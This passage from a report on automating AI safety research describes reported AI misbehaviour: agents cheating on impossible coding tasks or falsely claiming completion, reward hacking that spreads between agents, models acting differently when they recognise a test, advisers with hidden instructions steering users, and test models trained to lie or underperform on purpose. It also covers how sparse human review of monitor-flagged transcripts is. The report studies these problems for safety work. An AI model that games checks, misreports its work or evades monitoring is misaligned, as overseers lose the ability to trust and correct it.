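In the middle case, someone who wrongly treated the studies as independent would underestimate the danger by a factor of more than 16,000. A single study with a different blind spot would help far more than another ninety by the same agents, which would hardly change the 2.4%.

One plausible shared blind spot is that AI models can often recognise a test and may behave better because of it, which could make every behavioural test misleading at once. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. In about 1% of transcripts, the model mentioned that it might be in a test, but measurements of its internal activity showed signs of this awareness in 29%. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish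 production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned.

### Why AI's mistakes may be harder to spot

Human researchers also share assumptions and miss things. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to find, partly because developers train AI systems on human approval. This training removes only the mistakes that people notice. Human researchers want approval too, but it doesn't shape them as directly.

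AI may also make mistakes that nobody thinks to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could infer the test's purpose from the name. A reviewer could fix this in seconds but might never notice it, because a human researcher would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

Safety research done by AI can also be hard to trust because there is so much of it and because the agents are so similar. Copies of one model share their training and so tend to share their errors. A larger body of research contains more hidden connections between results and puts reviewers under pressure to hurry. If agents also invent the measures of success, one flawed measure of honesty can mislead every later study that tries to improve scores on it. Eventually the case for a system's safety might rest on ideas that people can't follow,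 so they couldn't find the errors in it.

These arguments are predictions, and nobody has yet measured whether reviewers miss more errors in alignment research done by AI than in research done by people. The argument about approval is probably the strongest, because more training of the same kind makes the problem worse. The amount of research may matter less, because if a few experiments could settle whether a system is safe, people could read only those. They would still have to trust whoever picked them.

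### Cheating and false reports

Bowkis and colleagues set scheming aside, but agents that aren't scheming can still be dishonest. They cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing 29% of the time. Both models date from the spring of 2026, and an impossible task is the worst case for honesty. In the August study by Chen and colleagues, agents worked on measurable safety problems, and monitors flagged only 2.4% of their methods for cheating. But hard alignment problems may be more like the impossible tasks, since researchers do not know in advance whether a solution exists.

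Tools built for research have similar problems. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2, which carry out machine learning studies from the first idea to the finished paper. Both could violate research integrity norms without making it obvious. According to NDTV's *New study claims AI agents may be skilled researchers*, Shah warned that the violations were subtle enough for a human author to miss.

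Asking an agent what it has been doing may not help much. A commenter on the forum post *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* described an agent that had drifted into chasing its score. It returned to normal research after a fresh start, but relapsed when it lost its place on the leaderboard. The commenter said that an agent's answer to a direct question is the weakest kind of evidence, because it also depends on what the agent expects the questioner to want.

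Agents can also learn from one another to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The agent could honestly submit correct code and fail the test, report the fault, or break the instructions by writing code that produced the answer the test expected.

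When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in this record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Cheating also carried over to another problem. After seeing an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second one in the same conversation, even though its record was blank, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no teammate's work on the first problem. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared.

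Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest teammates greatly reduced cheating. In one team experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But warnings were much less effective once the record had marked a cheat as accepted.

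Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the figures do not measure how common such cheating is in real research. The results still make it harder to assume that agents make mistakes independently. Ten agents that read each other's work may provide closer to one independent check than ten. Agents often share their work because it helps them, as Chen and colleagues' agents did through a leaderboard, so keeping some of them apart would sacrifice some of that help.

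### How much people read

AI monitors at Anthropic flag one or two in every thousand transcripts of agents' work on the company's most-used internal platform, which comes to about 100,000 flagged transcripts a week. People read roughly 50 of those, so Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review at most about one transcript in a million. OpenAI's reports imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding sessions is sent for review.

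People could not read everything AI agents write, even if they did no other work. Lermen estimates that in a day, 10,000 agents working continuously would write about a trillion tokens, while 1,000 people reading full time would read about 100 million words. The agents would write around ten thousand times as much as the people could read. The problem already exists on a smaller scale. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

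These figures are less worrying than they sound. Reviewers of human studies don't read every message the researchers sent each other, and a small sample is enough to find a common problem. If 2.4% of transcripts contained cheating, a random sample of 50 would include at least one case about 70% of the time. If only one in 10,000 contained sabotage, the chance of including a case would be 0.5%. People therefore depend on AI monitors to select transcripts that might show rare misbehaviour, and the monitors may have the same blind spots as the agents they watch.

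No one knows how well the human reviewers do, either. Companies have tested their AI monitors by planting bad behaviour in transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who read what the monitors flag. They suggest copying American airport security, which projects fake images of weapons onto X-ray screens and counts how many the staff spot.

Even fast detection and review may not stop an agent quickly. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours.

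### Whose judgement is it?

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that experts who hand work to an agent usually assume that they still make the decisions that matter. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption in a randomised trial from the same project. Fifty professional analysts each worked with a Claude agent to determine whether an advice programme for farmers was worth expanding. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip decided which of two reasonable options the agent would favour at each of several points. The agent then made the best honest case for that option.

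The analysts had to decide, for example, whether to measure productivity per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether large farms should count for more (新智元, *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制*, 2026). Each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, and the programme needed to raise productivity by only 3% or 4% to be worth expanding.

On these analytical choices, the analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. More than half thought the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

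The trial does not show that experts will accept bad advice, because both options were defensible and an analyst with no strong view lost little by following the agent. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent was also instructed to change its position if the data clearly went against it, and that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration is a flaw, but a gap between 86% and 50% is hard to explain by flexible analysis alone.

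The result matters for safety research because a safety assessment involves many choices of this kind, such as how much weight to give a test or whether an odd result is a warning or a fluke. If an agent leans the same way on every such choice, it could determine the conclusion without saying anything false. People might believe they had reached the conclusion themselves. If many teams use the same model, they could all agree because of its leanings, and human review would add to the shared error.

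A separate experiment shows that people can also follow advice that is bad for them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people consult AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), these advisers raised the odds that people would prefer the worse option by roughly five to eight times, and most participants still called them helpful. The participants were not experts judging work in their own field, and such experts might do better. But neither experiment gives much reason to think people will notice when an AI system is steering them.

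### Reasons for more trust

Human research is a poor standard to compare AI with, because it has serious errors of its own. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (IT之家, 2026) reports that in the farming trial, 55% of the analyses people did without AI had serious errors in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The comparison is weak, because the people without AI were eleven analysts who had chosen not to use it. Still, an agent could plausibly prevent coding errors while also taking over the judgement calls. Safety research would benefit from fewer coding errors but might suffer from leaving those calls to the agent, and a reviewer who saw only the cleaner code could trust the results too much.

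Some results also require little trust in the AI that produced them. Anthropic's researchers reply to Bowkis and colleagues that research on alignment failures with public benchmarks is comparatively safe to automate, because an objective score can expose errors that a human judge would miss. Mathematics is an even better case. Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents produced 130 billion tokens, which would take one person thousands of years to read, but nobody has to read them because a computer has checked the proof.

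Safety research could make more use of proofs, but a proof is only as useful as the statement it proves, and nobody has a mathematical statement that means "this system will not scheme". Benchmarks have a similar limit, because someone has to judge whether a good score means the system will behave well outside the benchmark. Checkable results can make up a growing share of the evidence, but someone will still have to judge whether that evidence shows the system is safe.

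Models may also become more honest. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this. However, which models cheat least may depend on the setting. In another group's experiments, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

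Even honest agents could make sincere mistakes on fuzzy tasks. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. One is to train agents on related tasks that people can judge, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope the skill carries over to designing better tests. This is close to Carlsmith's plan, and it faces the same difficulty. If people can't judge performance on the real task, they can't directly measure whether the skill carried over. They would need a theory of how training generalises, which does not exist yet.

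The other remedy is scalable oversight, which breaks a judgement into smaller parts that people can check. For example, a human judging a debate between two AI systems might need to settle only the one point on which the whole argument depends. This works best when the argument is a chain of logic. A safety assessment usually relies on many uncertain pieces of evidence, and existing methods have no good way to combine them when several could be wrong together. Some parts will also remain hard to judge. Bowkis and colleagues still think the method is useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true.

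Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies want to solve much of this anyway. An AI system that flatters its users or fakes its results is a bad product, and drug research and business strategy also need good judgement without quick feedback. But companies may develop methods for solving these problems too late in takeoff to help with alignment. Commercial users can also tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a safety assessment, because a company can try again after a product fails.

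### The last step

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms". If people hand all of the research to an AI system, including the checking, then creating that system is the last alignment work they do, and whether they have aligned it is settled by then.

Conitzer doubts that people can do this last piece well while they have such a poor idea of what will follow. In October he took part in a working group that tried to list the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. Suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to preventing AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the members were imagining very different futures.

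He allows one possible exception, an AI system that could simulate people faithfully, because it would in a sense still be consulting them. But nobody can build such a simulation today, and a rough one would rely on the system's own learned model of people, which is one of the things alignment has to get right.

Conitzer's point is true of full handoff almost by definition. Whether it defeats the plan depends on how hard the last step is. Carlsmith partly answers this by arguing that building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the MVP. People would have to align an AI researcher of roughly human ability and could leave the rest to it.

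However, Bowkis and colleagues argue that a well-meaning AI doing safety research could still approve a dangerous successor. Before handing the research over, people would need evidence that the system can judge questions without clear-cut answers well and catch its own mistakes over many generations. Gathering that evidence is a smaller task than solving alignment for every future system, but this is the evidence that people are worst at checking.

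Building an alignment MVP does not have to mean handing research over to AI for good. AI could do the research while people read the results and intervene when they find a problem. Conitzer thinks this may fail if the research moves too fast or becomes too complicated, even if the AI tries to help. In the extreme case, he suggests, asking people for their views would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. He accepts that automated alignment research is "better than nothing" if companies are going to start recursive self-improvement regardless, but he considers relying on it desperate.

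According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at the AI companies still set the direction of research and make the most consequential decisions about training and releasing models. The companies expect that at some point in 2027 or 2028, AI will be developing its successors without human involvement.

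## Which problems must be worked on before AI can help?

People need to start early on problems that will arise before AI is capable enough to help with them, and on solutions that depend on something AI can't speed up, such as holding an election, building a factory or getting another country to agree. They can leave a lot of other work until later, including much of the planning and drafting that governments usually do first.

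### The case for leaving everything except alignment

On one view, alignment is the only problem worth preparing for. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is misaligned and takes over, nobody will benefit from earlier preparations for new weapons, political crises or the division of resources in space. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve those problems, and it will be much better at them than today's experts.

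MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), of Forethought, reject this conclusion in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, but they accept the reasoning for some kinds of work. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, people who search for new drugs by hand today make a difference only until then. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also mostly postpone preparing for nanotechnology and for technology that reshapes human preferences, because they expect both to come late in takeoff. They still want a few people to become experts in these technologies, because the technologies could complicate other problems.

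The argument for waiting is incomplete because an aligned superintelligence will solve everyone else's problems only if the people who control it want it to.

The same argument applies within alignment. A company that plans to build an alignment MVP is already leaving most alignment research to AI, so it also needs to know which work must be done before AI can help.

### Problems that come first and chances that expire

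A seizure of power could come before AI is able to help prevent it. A small group might use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company. More capable AI would arrive later, but the group would control it, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of AI taking over on its own, because AI can take over more easily with help from people who already have power.

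One way to prepare is to decide now what AI systems should refuse to do. For example, if developers tell a system to obey both the US Constitution and the president, they must also decide how sure it should be that a presidential order is unconstitutional before it refuses. AI could help draft a rule, but companies have to choose one and train their models to follow it before a president gives such an order.

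Other problems will arrive later, but the best chance to deal with them may be now. Countries are discussing rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, and those rules could affect how many armed drones they build during takeoff. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027. The last significant agreement has lasted almost 60 years with little change, so new rules could still apply when AI makes resources in space far more valuable.

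AI researchers have some influence that may disappear sooner. Because companies need them, researchers could exert pressure by agreeing not to work for any company or government that crosses certain lines. Once AI can do their jobs, a threat to leave will have little effect.

An early agreement can also delay a problem until AI can help with it. If countries agreed not to send probes beyond the Solar System without broad approval, they could use superintelligence to think about how to settle other stars before anyone began.

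### Deals between rivals who don't know who will win

The United States and China could each promise that, if it reaches superintelligence first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them.

A guaranteed 20% of the world's resources and a 20% chance of getting all of them give a country the same share on average. But takeoff could make the world so rich that a fifth of its resources would meet almost every need a country has, and the other four fifths would add much less. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a share is its square root, so all the resources are worth 1. The guaranteed 20% is then worth about 0.45, while the gamble is worth 0.2. The country would need about a 45% chance of winning for the gamble to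 be equally good.

The same assumption shows why such deals get harder over time. A country with a chance p of winning everything will accept any guaranteed share above p², since the square root of p² is p. If it has only one rival, the rival will accept anything above (1 − p)². The share left for them to bargain over is:

1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader would accept | Smallest share the rival would accept | Share left to bargain over |
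|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Once it is certain who will win, the winner has no selfish reason to share. Even before then, a strong favourite has little to gain from agreeing to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it, but it is only about 12% better if the value of resources grows with their square root. A government that values the last tenth of the world's resources as much as the first gains nothing from swapping the chance for the guaranteed share.

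The winner would also be tempted to break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard, and they hope AI can help, for instance through systems that verifiably enforce a treaty. But this technology may not exist until one country is far ahead. Negotiators could settle the terms early and add enforcement as soon as AI makes it possible, though the leading country might have lost interest in the treaty by then.

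Similar deals are possible within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to take over the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that much power from AI, those people will have more reason to resist new limits.

### Which delays come from thinking?

Treaties and new institutions take years to create. Changing who is in charge can also be slow, because political terms usually last several years and replacing a chief executive can take months or longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think some of this work must begin long before takeoff. Whether this is true of a particular project depends on what makes it slow.

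AI can shorten delays that come from thinking, such as analysing options or drafting rules, but only up to a point. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra pointed out that a deep theoretical problem may need several insights, each building on the last. 100 AI systems working in parallel would not solve such a problem 100 times as fast, because they can't start looking for the second insight until one of them has found the first.

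Getting people's consent is harder to speed up. Cotra thinks AI could help work out an agreement that would benefit both the United States and China, and a way to enforce it. But people from the two countries would probably still have to meet, talk it over and ratify something they felt good about. AI also wouldn't make elections happen sooner.

Construction and manufacturing depend on materials, machines and workers. For example, Chan and colleagues write that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to patients one at a time.

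People also learn slowly. AI tutors might help, but human learning is unlikely to speed up as much as technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to a century of ordinary progress in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Suppose a treaty normally takes four years, with one year for analysis and drafting and three for consultation, consent and ratification. If AI speeds up the analysis and drafting tenfold, the treaty still takes 3.1 years, which is longer than many estimates of the whole window for AI-assisted work.

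The talks on autonomous weapons show that thinking is not always the main obstacle. Countries have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under a UN convention on conventional weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the convention's 128 member states failed in November to start treaty negotiations because they decide by consensus and several military powers, including the United States and Russia, objected. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Experts will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterward whether it should be binding.

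Better analysis would probably not have changed Russia's answer, but an earlier start might not have either, so the case only partly supports the argument for starting early. Extra years help when a process has many steps or when people need time to change their minds, but they don't help much if a government with a veto doesn't want the result.

Cotra thinks an idea such as a treaty to slow AI progress and use AI's labour on safety takes years to become familiar. Until then, leaders may not even think of asking AI to work out the details. This is a reason not to count on governments speeding up during takeoff, although they sometimes act much faster in an emergency and takeoff may look like one.

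Countries could also agree now to rules that take effect later. For resources in space, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreements that apply only once an intelligence explosion has begun. Separately, they propose defining that moment by a threshold, such as when AI has automated half of machine learning researchers' work. Governments may find it easier to accept a limit that does not yet restrict them. But to tell when it applies, they would need a better measure than companies now publish, because rivals would have an incentive to interpret a vague one differently.

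### What to start now

A project's lead time can also be too long. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60% chance that AI research will no longer need people by the end of 2028. If that happens, a five-year project that starts today will probably finish too late to help with takeoff, while a six-month project may be able to wait. Projects that need roughly one to three years are the urgent ones. Five-year projects are still worth some effort, because Clark's estimate leaves up to a 40% chance that people have longer.

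In an October 2025 interview with Wiblin, Cotra recommended asking what AI systems will be worst placed to do when the window for AI-assisted work opens. By then they will understand the situation better than anyone does today, and they will think faster. People can contribute more now by starting projects that take a long time to set up, such as stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines. AI might be able to help someone make a biological weapon before it can help much with building these defences.

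In the same interview, Cotra explained why AI might be better at proposing such projects than at carrying them out. People can quickly judge whether a proposal looks good, and developers can train AI on those judgments. It is much harder to train AI to run a team of thousands for a year. Wiblin imagined an AI that designs the perfect device for stopping a new weapon and tells people to make ten billion of them, but can't help with the manufacturing.

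Cotra also wants governments to remove the red tape that makes it harder for them to adopt AI. Otherwise, she warned, companies will have fast cars while their regulators have horses and buggies. In March 2025, civil servants working on sensitive subjects in the United States and Britain couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested changing the rules for buying AI tools, arranging confidentiality agreements with AI companies and training staff before they urgently needed AI advice.

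Chan and colleagues want governments to begin many preparations now because "legal, institutional, and physical safeguards can take years to establish". Their recommendations have three aims:

- Governments should find out how far companies have automated AI research. They could require standard reports, have independent auditors test systems before companies use them internally, or place auditors inside the companies.
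- They should prepare ways to steer takeoff or hold it back. These include tools for checking whether rivals are keeping an agreement, isolated networks for some tests, and war games.
- They should prepare society to adapt. This means emergency plans for mass unemployment or loss of control over AI, better medical defences against biological attacks, and legal limits on how governments themselves use AI.

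Much of the work of preparing governments is writing, and AI can already do a lot of that. It could draft an emergency plan quickly, but officials who have never rehearsed the plan may not be able to follow it. Companies won't have to file reports until a law requires it, and auditors will need staff who understand what they are auditing. In 2025, Cotra thought governments lacked regulators with the technical depth to check how companies divide their compute between safety and capabilities. Governments would therefore do well to spend the time before takeoff passing laws, hiring people and holding rehearsals, even if some detailed plans are still rough.

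### Sorting safety projects

In a reply to *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a commenter recommended three kinds of work before the window opens:

- problems people must solve before they can use AI safely and productively for research, such as how to oversee its work
- problems that AI research labour won't speed up much, such as very conceptual research and policy
- problems that a few years of human work could make much easier for AI, such as those studied by the theory team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that looks for mathematical approaches to alignment

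People can leave other problems until AI can solve them, or hand them to AI now if it already can. The table applies this to five projects.

| Project | Why people should work on it now, or not | What is hard to speed up |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor that catches AI researchers sabotaging their work | People need it to use AI safely | Finding out whether the monitor misses anything |
| A US–China agreement to share the benefits of AI | AI won't speed it up much | Consent and ratification |
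| A stockpile of protective equipment | AI won't speed it up much | Manufacturing and storage |
| A mathematical definition of a good explanation of a model's behaviour | Human work could make the rest easier for AI | Finding the right definition |
| Reducing sycophancy in a small model | AI can already do most of it | Writing good tests |

The monitor is the most urgent of the research projects because people need it before they can safely use AI on the others.

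Policy work, such as negotiating a treaty, is hard to speed up because people have to agree. Conceptual research is also hard to speed up, because people struggle to judge it even when AI does the thinking quickly. Human work on a conceptual question is therefore most useful now if it makes people better judges of AI's answers or leads to a way of testing them. The work can wait if it only produces more arguments of the kind AI could soon write.

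The case for making problems easier for AI has changed since the commenter wrote in 2025. "A few years" may now be longer than the time left, which counts against the slower theoretical projects. But AI has become much better at mathematics, so researchers gain more when they succeed in making a problem easier for it. OpenAI's agents could resolve the Navier–Stokes problem partly because mathematicians had already stated it precisely. If a theorist can make a vague alignment question that precise next year, AI might answer it in the time left.

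Some projects belong in different rows at different stages. To build good tests for sycophancy, people first had to decide what counted as giving in to a user and how to measure it. Once those tests existed, the agents in the August study by Chen and colleagues could do most of the remaining work. Cotra suggested that funders and the people they support keep testing whether AI can do their work, and researchers could repeat that test partway through a project.

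## What can people prepare now so that AI researchers achieve more later?

People can help future AI researchers most by making vague safety problems specific enough to test reliably, and by learning a subject well enough to notice when a test's results are misleading. They can also write up unfinished research for AI to complete, and practice work they will later have to do quickly. Some of this preparation will be wasted, because nobody knows exactly what AI systems will look like during takeoff.

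### Automating a process and automating research

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes two kinds of automation in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025). In pipeline automation, AI carries out a process that people designed. In research automation, AI also comes up with the ideas and decides how to test them.

Hobbhahn thought people could automate many safety processes with the AI of April 2025. For example, interpretability researchers look inside a model for patterns of activity that represent particular concepts. Once they have a method for finding the patterns, AI can label thousands of them by reading the texts that activate each one. AI can also write tests of a model's behaviour. Hobbhahn suggested starting with simple tests, giving the AI more expert knowledge, and then letting agents build complex simulated environments while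 people choose which dangers to test for.

He wants teams to be able to plug a new model into such a process on the day it arrives. Suppose a company wants to use a new model for safety research, monitored by a trusted model. Before the new model is ready, the safety team prepares tests for deliberate underperformance, collusion and serious misalignment. It also prepares the work it wants done, such as automated attacks on the company's own safeguards. When the model arrives, the team tests for deliberate underperformance first, because the other results are of little use if the model is underperforming on purpose. It then confirms that it has a monitor it can trust, runs the misalignment tests and starts the model on the prepared work.

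Hobbhahn was much more sceptical that the AI of 2025 could automate research, but he thought people could prepare by writing well-defined project proposals and building good measures of progress. The measures would have to work for sorting thousands of AI proposals, even when people had little time to understand each one and the AI might be trying to game the score. He also wanted safety methods that reliably improve with more compute, and asked which method could turn a billion dollars of compute into a predictable gain in safety.

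### What people have tried since

Hobbhahn expected AI to progress from well-defined half-hour projects to four-hour ones, then to poorly defined projects of a day or more, and eventually to months of independent work. In practice, longer projects have not always required more independence. In the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, agents worked for up to 48 hours on problems that people had defined very thoroughly. The study falls between Hobbhahn's two categories because the agents thought of the methods, while people designed the process that ran and scored them.

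After its April project on weak supervisors, Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research was moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. It released the project's test environment, datasets and baseline results for others to build on. The post *takes on automating alignment* (2026) similarly advises people to look for measurable tasks that are alignment problems or would indirectly improve alignment.

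Progress seems slower outside the large companies. Africa reported that LASR and FAR, two safety research groups, had early-stage schemes to automate their projects. Anthropic, by contrast, was encouraging its staff to have AI do as much of their work as possible. It told the teams that train its models about the limits staff ran into, and made videos of Claude at work to help people check what Claude had done.

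One critic of this emphasis on scores, in a discussion of *towards alignment auditing as a numbers go up science*, wanted junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does instead of optimising somebody else's measure, which the critic thought was bound to be bad. The critic also argued that predicting which open problems special relativity would solve was about as hard as inventing the theory. This is a good reason not to expect a benchmark to lead AI to a new theory of alignment, but it is a weaker objection to measuring failures that people already understand, such as sycophancy.

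### Leaving research for AI to finish

Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that projects that would take people decades are still worth working on now, even if AI is going to transform research within a few years. Even a research programme that is far from complete, he says, gives people something to direct future AI towards, so they can rely less on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue. He has in mind fields with few immediate uses, such as decision theory and agent foundations (the theoretical study of goal-directed agents).

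On the multiplicative model, such work also makes the people who do it better at directing AI later. One reader of Nesov's post compared this work to research on ageing, much of which consists of collecting data about very slow processes. AI could analyse thirty years of measurements in a day, but only if somebody had started taking them thirty years earlier.

Nikola Jurkovic objected that AI workers will not necessarily take up the research, because the people directing them must either choose it or defer to AI systems that choose it. If a company's leaders don't respect a programme, all the human work on it may be wasted. Jurkovic therefore thinks researchers with long-term projects should now put much more effort into making their work credible, including by developing a widely accepted explanation of how it would reduce risk. Jurkovic also thinks they should build the credentials and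 relationships that would get them hired to supervise agents. Jurkovic would leave labour-intensive engineering until AI makes it much less work, but notes that impressive engineering can make a programme more credible.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that company leaders may not matter much. As long as one company keeps selling access to nearly the best models, he argued, outsiders can direct AI researchers themselves, and they would do better to learn that skill. Other commenters doubted that companies would keep selling such access or that outsiders could afford enough compute.

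The credibility problem may be smaller than it looked in April 2025, because trying an idea has become cheap. If a trial costs as little as Anthropic's April project, a manager can let agents try a research programme without believing in it. However, somebody still has to judge what the agents produce, which for theoretical work may cost far more than the compute. A programme is more likely to get a trial if its human researchers have written down its assumptions, the approaches that failed and a result that would show the whole idea is wrong.

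Charbel-Raphaël, a critic in the same discussion, accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory was better than nothing but guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. It also takes time away from work on current models or policy, and if the theory is mistaken, handing it to AI could entrench the mistake. He suspected that theorists might find Nesov's argument attractive partly because it justifies what they already do. The point about time is right. Nesov shows that unfinished work can be valuable, but not that it is more valuable than the alternatives.

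### A research package for lie detectors

Lie detectors for AI models are a good example of what AI researchers would need, because people have already done much of the groundwork. Most are probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. The problem is finding out whether a detector that works on today's models will work on the next ones.

A package for AI should start with a precise question that defines its terms. For example, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. The question should also specify what is being carried over to the new model. *Did you lie?* trained a new probe for each model, which tests whether the training recipe still works, while *Rift* (2026) tested whether a probe trained on one family of models could detect deception in another. Finally, the question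 needs a standard of success. A mediocre detector can be useful in an audit alongside other tools, but a claim such as "this model does not have goal G, with 95% probability" needs a far better one. The question might therefore be whether a detector, retrained for the new model, catches at least 90% of lies while wrongly flagging at most 1% of honest answers.

The package also needs data. Cooney and colleagues asked each trivia question under two sets of instructions, one encouraging honesty and the other encouraging a lie. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under neutral instructions, which is evidence that it had learned the answer. This gave them about 5,000 examples for testing the detectors and another 3,000, with different questions and instructions, for tuning them. Agents can rerun the whole procedure on a new model without human guidance.

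Existing datasets have gaps that people could fill now. The lie-detection case study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained probes on one kind of lie and tested them on three others. The dataset it used, Liars' Bench, had all three for Llama but only one for Gemma and two for Mistral and Qwen, which makes it hard to compare models. Cooney and colleagues also found unreliable labels in part of that dataset. An agent that optimised a detector against wrong labels would train it to repeat the mistakes.

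Lies that a model tells on instruction may differ from lies it has learned in training, so the package needs test models trained to have known flaws. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 such models. One treats the user as female but hides this. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb, but when asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on mathematics questions asked in English.

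The hard part was showing that these models hold the beliefs they lie about. A model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it, or might only be repeating the phrase. Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence of real hidden beliefs in seven existing families of test models. They checked their own models' written reasoning for the belief, then tested whether the belief also affected new tasks, such as the translation. Their newer gender models acted on the belief in 78% of such cases, and the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems.

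The results show why the test models are worth the trouble. The main score was:

balanced accuracy = (share of lies caught + share of honest answers cleared) / 2

A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5. On instructed lies, the two probes and a classifier based on the model's answers to unrelated questions had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On trained lies, their scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A detector with a score of 0.65 would catch only 31% of lies if it wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers.

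Agents will try thousands of variations, so the measure has to be hard to game, and even careful people get this wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the released code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the share of lies caught fell to 73%. *Rift* reports that its prompts for lies averaged 73 tokens and its honest prompts 43, so a probe could score well by detecting long prompts. After researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length, a probe trained on English lies still worked in four other languages, but transfer between model families became less reliable.

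A commenter on Hobbhahn's post suggested treating a measure of safety like published software, with a number and a public list of changes for each version. People would earn rewards for finding ways to raise the score without improving safety. The designers would keep some test questions secret, and human reviewers would check 1–2% of the automatic judgements.

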